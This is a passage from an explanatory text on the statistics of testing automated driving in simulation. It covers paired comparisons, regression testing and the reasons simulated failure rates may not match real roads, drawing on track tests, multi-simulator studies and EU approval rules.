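But two intervals can overlap even when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals of the expert and TFv6 also overlap slightly, yet the same calculation gives an interval of 0.04 to 0.24 for their difference, which is entirely above zero. Calculating an interval for the difference is more reliable than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

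PlanT 2.0's three checkpoints differ by up to 0.09, more than twice the gap between TFv6 and the best of them. Because the comparison includes only one TFv6 checkpoint, even a clear lead would support a claim about that checkpoint, not about TFv6's design. The interval for the third PlanT checkpoint has zero width because all runs of the same kind had the same outcome.

### Comparing in pairs

A paired comparison runs both systems on the same scenarios and analyses the differences in their scores. A hard scenario lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. Using the same random seeds for both systems can do the same for traffic. If both face the same dense traffic with seed 3, neither gains an advantage from it.

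The variance of the difference between scores A and B is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if both systems tend to do well with the same seeds. The table shows invented benchmark scores for an old and a new version, both when the seed reproduces the traffic and when it does not. The new version gets the same five scores in both cases, but in a different order.

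| Seed | Old version | New version, same traffic | Difference | New version, different traffic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 84 | +2 | 79 | −3 |
| 2 | 90 | 91 | +1 | 89 | −1 |
| 3 | 76 | 79 | +3 | 91 | +15 |
| 4 | 88 | 89 | +1 | 87 | −1 |
| 5 | 84 | 87 | +3 | 84 | 0 |
| Average | 84 | 86 | +2 | 86 | +2 |
| Standard deviation | 5.5 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

With the same traffic, the 95% interval for the improvement is 0.8 to 3.2 points, so the new version is better on this benchmark. With different traffic, the interval is −7.1 to 11.1 when runs are paired by seed and −5.4 to 9.4 when they are not, so pairing makes the result slightly less precise.

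Real simulators often fall between these cases. If the shared traffic accounts for half of the variance in each system's score, pairing halves the number of runs needed. Because a shared seed does not guarantee the same outcome in CARLA, *Beyond Infraction Scores* pools the seeds of each scenario variant instead of pairing runs by seed. Pairing by scenario still works because the road layout and the planned event stay the same.

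The MOVER experiments show how much the number of pairs matters. Li and colleagues compared MOVER, an extension that gives extra weight to selected parts of the scene, with a version that spreads this weight evenly. They trained both versions with the same three seeds and matched the simulator conditions. MOVER scored higher in all three pairs, by 0.36, 0.35 and 1.10 points. The average gain is 0.60, but with only three pairs, the 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 1.67, which includes zero.

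Pairing reduced the standard deviation of the difference from about 0.76 to 0.43. But an interval from only three pairs needs a large multiplier, which cancels most of this benefit. Without pairing, the interval would be −0.62 to 1.82. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, five pairs would be enough to put the whole interval above zero.

### Testing a new version against the old one

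Regression testing checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The simplest method is to run every scenario once with each version and list those that passed before and fail now. When verdicts vary from run to run, this list will contain many false alarms.

In the earlier example, 80% of scenarios fail in 2% of runs and the other 20% fail in half of runs. Two runs of the same software on 220 scenarios with this mix would disagree on about 29. About 14 of these would look like new faults and about 14 like repairs, although the software had not changed. A team can measure this disagreement on its own scenarios by running the old version twice and comparing the verdicts.

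A more reliable comparison has four steps:

1. Run the old version again alongside the new one, on the same computers and with the same test software, instead of using its old score.
2. Use the same scenarios and seeds for both versions, with several runs of each scenario.
3. Calculate the average difference for each scenario, then use the spread of these differences to find the standard error of the overall change.
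4. Rerun the scenarios that seem to have got worse, and judge them by the new runs only.

Suppose 14 of the 220 scenarios look worse in the first screening and, as the last step, the team runs each of them 20 times with each version. That takes 560 runs, compared with 8,800 for all 220 scenarios. Because the team is checking 14 scenarios at once, it should require stronger evidence for each. With a Bonferroni correction and Fisher's exact test, a scenario that never failed with the old version would have to fail at least eight times in 20 with the new one. The first screening can miss faults. If a scenario's failure probability rises from 2% to 30%, one run of each version shows a change from pass to fail only 29% of the time.

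Failing to find a significant difference does not show that the new version is safe to release. The team should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, then check whether the interval rules out a larger one. If MOVER were an update and the team accepted a loss of up to one point, the interval from −0.47 to 1.67 would be good enough for release, even though it doesn't prove an improvement. A release decision concerns one model, so the team doesn't need to train others with new seeds.

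An average score can also improve while the system loses an important ability. In the warehouse tests, the researchers trained the robot's whole navigation model further on demonstrations. Its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50, and it passed cleanly through every gap that was wide enough. But when the gap between stacks of cartons was too narrow, the new version drove into the cartons in all 15 runs, whereas the old version had stopped in all 15.

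## Whether a failure rate in simulation carries over to the road

A failure rate from a simulator describes a simulated car. A developer who uses it as an estimate for the road relies on five premises, often without stating them:

1. The scenarios represent the situations that the car will meet on the road, in the right proportions.
2. The variation between runs resembles the variation between real encounters of the same kind.
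3. The simulated sensors, physics and road users provoke the same behaviour from the driving system as real ones would.
4. The checking rule detects the events that matter on the road.
5. The software and its timing are the same in the test as in the car.

If all five hold, the simulated failure rate estimates the real one. If one is false, the estimate can still be right by luck, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, but only road data could show that.

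### Repeating simulated tests on a track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a Lincoln sedan running the Apollo driving software. The car had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario in a digital copy of the test track, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2% of the simulations.

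They then picked seven versions and ran each one two to five times on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, five of the eight runs of versions that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, including one collision, and 14 of the 15 runs of versions safe in simulation were also safe. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a split this clear less than 1% of the time. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which tests to run on the track.

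The experiment says much less about the 2% failure rate. Taking the shares at face value, 62.5% of the simulated failures and 6.7% of the simulated passes would be unsafe on the track. The rate over all versions would then be

0.02 × 62.5% + 0.98 × 6.7% = 7.8%

This is about four times the simulated rate, and most of it comes from a single unsafe run in a version close to the failure boundary. Counting only the clearly safe versions, which had no unsafe runs in five, gives 1.3%, but five passes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 45%. When failures are rare, the real rate depends mainly on how many of the simulated passes are wrong, and a track test of a few hand-picked dangerous cases gives a poor estimate of that number.

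Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

Newer tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, don't fill this gap. Liu and colleagues ran ten cases there with a dummy car and a dummy child, and a Tesla running Full Self-Driving passed them all, but they did not test its software in simulation. They did test Autoware in both settings, and its crashes on the track were similar in kind to those in the simulator. But on the track, a real Lincoln drove among virtual cars from the same traffic model, and Autoware received their exact positions, as it did in the simulator. The similarity is therefore mostly evidence about how the real vehicle responds to Autoware's commands.

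### Which situations the scenarios cover

Fremont and colleagues chose the length of the pedestrian's pause uniformly at random between one and three seconds, and chose the other two values in the same way. The 2% failure rate applies to pedestrians who behave like that, and nobody knows whether real pedestrians do.

Weighting situations by how often they occur corrects the proportions, but only for situations that someone thought to include. A suite of hard cases can also miss ordinary ones. In *Part I* of their work, Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

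Simulating whole trips is a good answer to this objection because situations then arise from the traffic itself. On such trips, Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout, but only when an entering car extended into its path at one particular position. Tests based on a list of scenarios would probably have missed this fault, which the developers fixed after Liu and colleagues reported it. Simulated trips are still limited to situations that the traffic model can produce.

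### Accidental and calibrated variation

Real encounters vary because roads get wet, sensors get dirty and drivers hesitate. Tests with real cars can be flaky too. Three of the seven versions that Fremont and colleagues tested were safe in some track runs and unsafe in others. In another version, the car's smallest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs.

A deterministic simulator hides this kind of fragility. In the merge example, the car fails if the two cars' distances to the merge point differ by 10 metres or less. Suppose real drivers make this difference vary with a standard deviation of 1 metre, while thread timing in the simulator makes it vary by only 0.2 metres.

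| Intended difference | Failure probability, deterministic simulator | Simulator with thread noise | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 100% | almost 100% | 84% |
| 9.5 m | 100% | 99% | 69% |
| 10.5 m | 0% | 0.6% | 31% |
| 11 m | 0% | almost 0% | 16% |
| 13 m | 0% | almost 0% | 0.1% |

Suppose that out of 1,000 merges, drivers intend a difference of 13 metres in 950, 11 metres in 40 and 9 metres in 10. The deterministic simulator and the one with thread noise both give a failure rate of 1.0%. The rate on the road is 1.6%, and it would be 8.3% if real drivers varied by 2 metres instead of 1. The road rate is higher because most merges are on the safe side of the boundary, so variation turns more passes into failures than failures into passes. A simulator's verdicts can therefore change between reruns even if it hasn't captured the variation on the road.

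There is no reason to expect the variation caused by thread scheduling in a simulator to match the variation on a real road. In the T-junction tests by Chance and colleagues, positions varied by only a few centimetres unless there was a collision. Differences in road friction have a much larger effect. Under full braking from 50 km/h, a car needs about 12.3 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.8 and 14.0 metres if it is 0.7. The simulated failure rate may also change if a laboratory buys a faster computer, even though the car and the road stay the same.

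Thread noise also differs from many real disturbances, which persist. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops from 50 km/h in 12.1 metres. If its brakes are 10% weaker throughout, it needs another 1.3 metres. If the braking force has a new random error of 10% at every step of 0.05 seconds, the errors largely cancel out and the stopping distance varies by only about 0.2 metres. A tester who simulates a persistent error as a new random error at every step will therefore underestimate its effect, even if the size of the error is right.

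Mixed verdicts show a small safety margin whatever their cause, but only for the quantity that the noise disturbs, such as the car's position. A car that passes consistently despite small changes in position may still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun, so consistent passes are weak evidence that the car is robust.

Some unintended variation belongs in the estimate. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, but five runs of the same simulated test produced different paths, so the differences must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Apollo's messages can also arrive late in a real car, but the car in this experiment had a different computer, so its delays may not have been similar.

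Developers can calibrate the variation in a simulation to measurements instead of relying on accidental noise. For their cut-in tests, Liu and colleagues took 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a collection of recorded traffic, and worked out how often each combination of distance and relative speed occurs. For whole trips, they built simulated drivers from data on human driving. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to Ann Arbor's.

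This supports the premise far better than thread noise could, but a crash rate can match because two errors cancel out. The researchers had no real data to compare with the simulated speeds, traffic density or waiting times at lights. The match also covers only human drivers among other human drivers. Autoware drives differently, overreacting in 81% of the cut-in tests, and recordings of human traffic don't show how drivers behave behind such a car.

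Track tests also vary by accident. The platform that moved the dummy could not start by itself after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Part of the spread from 3.4 to 14.4 metres may come from that person's timing. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from recordings of four track runs and used them to simulate each run five times. On a scale that combines metres and seconds, the simulated paths were on average 0.9 to 1.4 away from the real one, but only 0.2 to 0.4 away from each other. More reruns would therefore have made the estimate of the simulated path more precise without bringing it closer to the real one.

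A developer who wants variation that resembles the road could proceed as follows:

1. Measure the quantities that matter on real roads, such as friction, detection delays and how long pedestrians pause.
2. Draw values from these measurements for each run, and keep each value constant for as long as it would last in reality.
3. Repeat some runs with identical values to find out how much noise the simulator adds.
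4. Compare the spread of the results with repeated track runs that played no part in the calibration.

### Sensors, physics and road users

A simulator can reproduce how much results vary between runs and still get their average wrong. In 17 of 23 track runs, the real car stayed farther from the pedestrian at its closest point than the simulated car did. Fremont and colleagues also noticed that the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope.

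More detailed physics does not guarantee that a simulated failure rate carries over to the road. Sagmeister and colleagues built a model of their race car with 35 state variables, but they had no exact data for the tyres and suspension, so they adjusted these parameters until the simulated car behaved like the recorded one. The model reproduced the car's sideways error better than an earlier open-source model in almost every turn. Because the researchers had tuned it to recorded driving, this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction for a new track or a wet day would be. They also warn that real tests of the same car may not be comparable from one day to the next, so a single recorded lap is only one sample.

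A simulated test and a track test can also give the same verdict for different reasons. In one version of the pedestrian test, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and hit it. In another run of the same version, it detected the dummy but kept switching between yielding and overtaking. A simulator that gives the driving system exact positions could reproduce the second failure but not the first, which was the only collision on the track.

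Defenders of simple simulators can argue that a simulator only has to be realistic in ways that affect the driving system. This is a good reason to test planners separately, because a planner that receives a list of objects is unaffected by whether the trees look real. It doesn't justify using a simple simulator to test a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering, because any detail of the image might affect what the network does.

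### When several simulators agree

Track tests are expensive, so some researchers compare simulators with each other. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested three lane-keeping networks, each in two versions, on the same roads in BeamNG and in Udacity, a simulator originally made for teaching. They call the pair digital siblings. For each type of road, they multiplied the two failure probabilities, so the result is high only if the car often fails in both.

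The researchers compared the product of the two simulators' failure rates with failures in a digital twin, a simulator that copies one particular car. In four of six cases, the product correlated better with failures in the twin than either simulator did alone. For one network, the correlations were 0.65 for BeamNG, 0.58 for Udacity and 0.71 for the product. But the twin is also a simulator, and the car it copies is a 1:16 scale model, so the study contains no evidence from a road. The product is also unsuitable as a failure rate, because if a car fails half the time and both simulators correctly show this, the product is 25%.

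Digital siblings search for failures in each simulator separately and combine the results afterwards. In MultiSim, Sorokin and colleagues run every new road in two simulators during the search and favour roads on which both show a similar failure. They then rerun a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and call a failure valid if it occurs every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator. Part of the lead over single-simulator searches comes from how validity was tested, because their failures had to recur in both of the other simulators, while MultiSim's had already occurred in two of the three.

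The share of failures that were valid also varied widely around the average. With BeamNG and Donkey, the simulator of the small car, almost all of one network's failures were valid, compared with only 26% of another's.

"Valid" here means that a failure doesn't depend on the choice of simulator, not that it would happen on the road. The rule also discards many failures that occur only sometimes. A road on which the car fails in 80% of runs has only a 33% chance of producing five failures in a row. A failure in just one simulator may still happen on the road. The car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other simulators, which may explain many failures that occurred only there. Whether those failures matter depends on how sharply the real car can steer.

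For SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues compared a detailed simulator with a simple one on 592 scenarios. The simple simulator gives the driving system exact positions and uses simplified vehicle motion.

| Verdicts | Autoware | FrenetiX |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| Both fail | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Only one fails | 21.5% | 37.7% |
| Total agreement | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Agreement expected if the verdicts were unrelated | about 77% | about 67% |

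(The last row follows from precision and recall figures in the paper, whose labels for the two systems appear to be swapped. Those figures also contradict the paper's text on which simulator failed more scenarios.)

Nearly all of the 78.5% agreement consists of passes. Two testers who assigned passes and failures at the same rates without looking at the scenarios would have agreed about as often. The 1.7% is more relevant for anyone interested in failures.

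SimFusion uses the simple simulator only where a trained classifier predicts that it will agree with the detailed one. This works well for finding faults. It found 2.1 times as many failures, all confirmed in the detailed simulator, as a search that used only the detailed one. But it would be a poor way to measure a failure rate. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that SimFusion had not run in the detailed simulator because they had passed in the simple one. When they ran these scenarios in the detailed simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16% of the FrenetiX scenarios failed.

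The researchers treat the detailed simulator as the truth, but it also has limits. They ran CARLA in steps of 0.15 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.1 metres in each step. In the emergency-braking test, the car failed if it came within one metre of the pedestrian while moving, which is less than half that distance.

Agreement between simulators is good evidence of realism only if their errors are independent. Suppose two simulators each give the wrong verdict in 10% of scenarios. If their errors are independent, they agree in 82% of scenarios, and only 1.2% of the shared verdicts are wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, but 10% of the shared verdicts are wrong.

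Simulators share many errors because they leave out the same things. Two of the three simulators in the MultiSim study run on the same game engine, Unity, and the researchers deliberately gave all three the same asphalt road, green grass and sunny weather. Agreement among the simulators therefore cannot show how the car would drive in rain.

### What counts as a failure

Fremont and colleagues' 2.5-metre rule measures distance from the centre of the car, so a pedestrian at the limit is 40 centimetres from the bumper if in front of the car but 1.55 metres from the door if beside it. Some track runs therefore broke the rule without being near misses. Measuring from the surface of the car would give a different failure rate for the same driving.

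A rule can also count both dangerous and merely inconvenient outcomes as failures. In the SimFusion tests, FrenetiX failed if it came within half a metre of another vehicle or ended up more than two metres from its goal, so the total failure rate is not a crash rate.

Even collisions are hard to compare, because a simulator registers every contact, while official crash records usually omit minor ones that nobody reports. Liu and colleagues include impacts below 5 mph in Autoware's simulated crash rate, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. If half of Autoware's crashes were too minor for anyone to report, the factor would be about 500. Autoware would still look very unsafe, but for a car with a crash rate close to the human rate, the same correction could determine whether it looks safer than a human driver.

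Choosing a rule that matches the road data solves much of this problem. Storing the measurements behind each verdict also helps, because testers can then apply a new rule without rerunning the simulations.

### The software and its timing

The settings that make simulated verdicts steadier can make the timing less realistic. In synchronous mode, the simulator waits for the driving system to decide, so a system that takes 0.3 seconds gets the same verdict as one that takes 0.03. On the road, a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres in the 0.3 seconds the slower system takes to decide.

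Testers can deal with this by measuring how long the software takes on the car's own computer and delaying its commands in the simulator by that amount. They can also connect the real computer to the simulator (hardware-in-the-loop testing), but then the simulator must produce its sensor data in real time and can't run faster or slower.

The software version also has to match. Fremont and colleagues used Apollo 3.5 because it was the latest version their hardware supported, so their results provide little evidence about later versions.

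### Requirements in European law

In the EU, a manufacturer that relies on simulation to get a fully automated vehicle approved must also justify the simulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has a separate part on the credibility of the "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulator and the programs around it. That part sets out the components of a credibility assessment and the documents that go with them. According to its recitals, the regulation also sets criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published guidance that goes through the requirements annex by annex.

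Older rules for virtual testing of vehicles in general are less specific. *Annex VIII: Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods*, which also remains part of UK law, requires the manufacturer to supply a mathematical model that reflects the complexity of the vehicle or part. Its template for a virtual test includes boundary conditions and "load assumptions", which are better suited to testing the strength of a component than the decisions of a driving system.

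If a driving system's verdicts vary, comparing average simulated and real paths would not be enough to establish the simulation's credibility. The manufacturer would also have to show how much identical simulations differ, how much repeated track runs differ, and why the variation in simulation can represent the variation on the track.

The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to report certain occurrences once vehicles are in service. These reports can be used to check a simulated failure rate against the road, and a rate that is far too high can be detected quickly. If a simulator correctly predicts three crashes per 1,000 miles, a car has only a 5% chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash. Low rates take many more miles to check.
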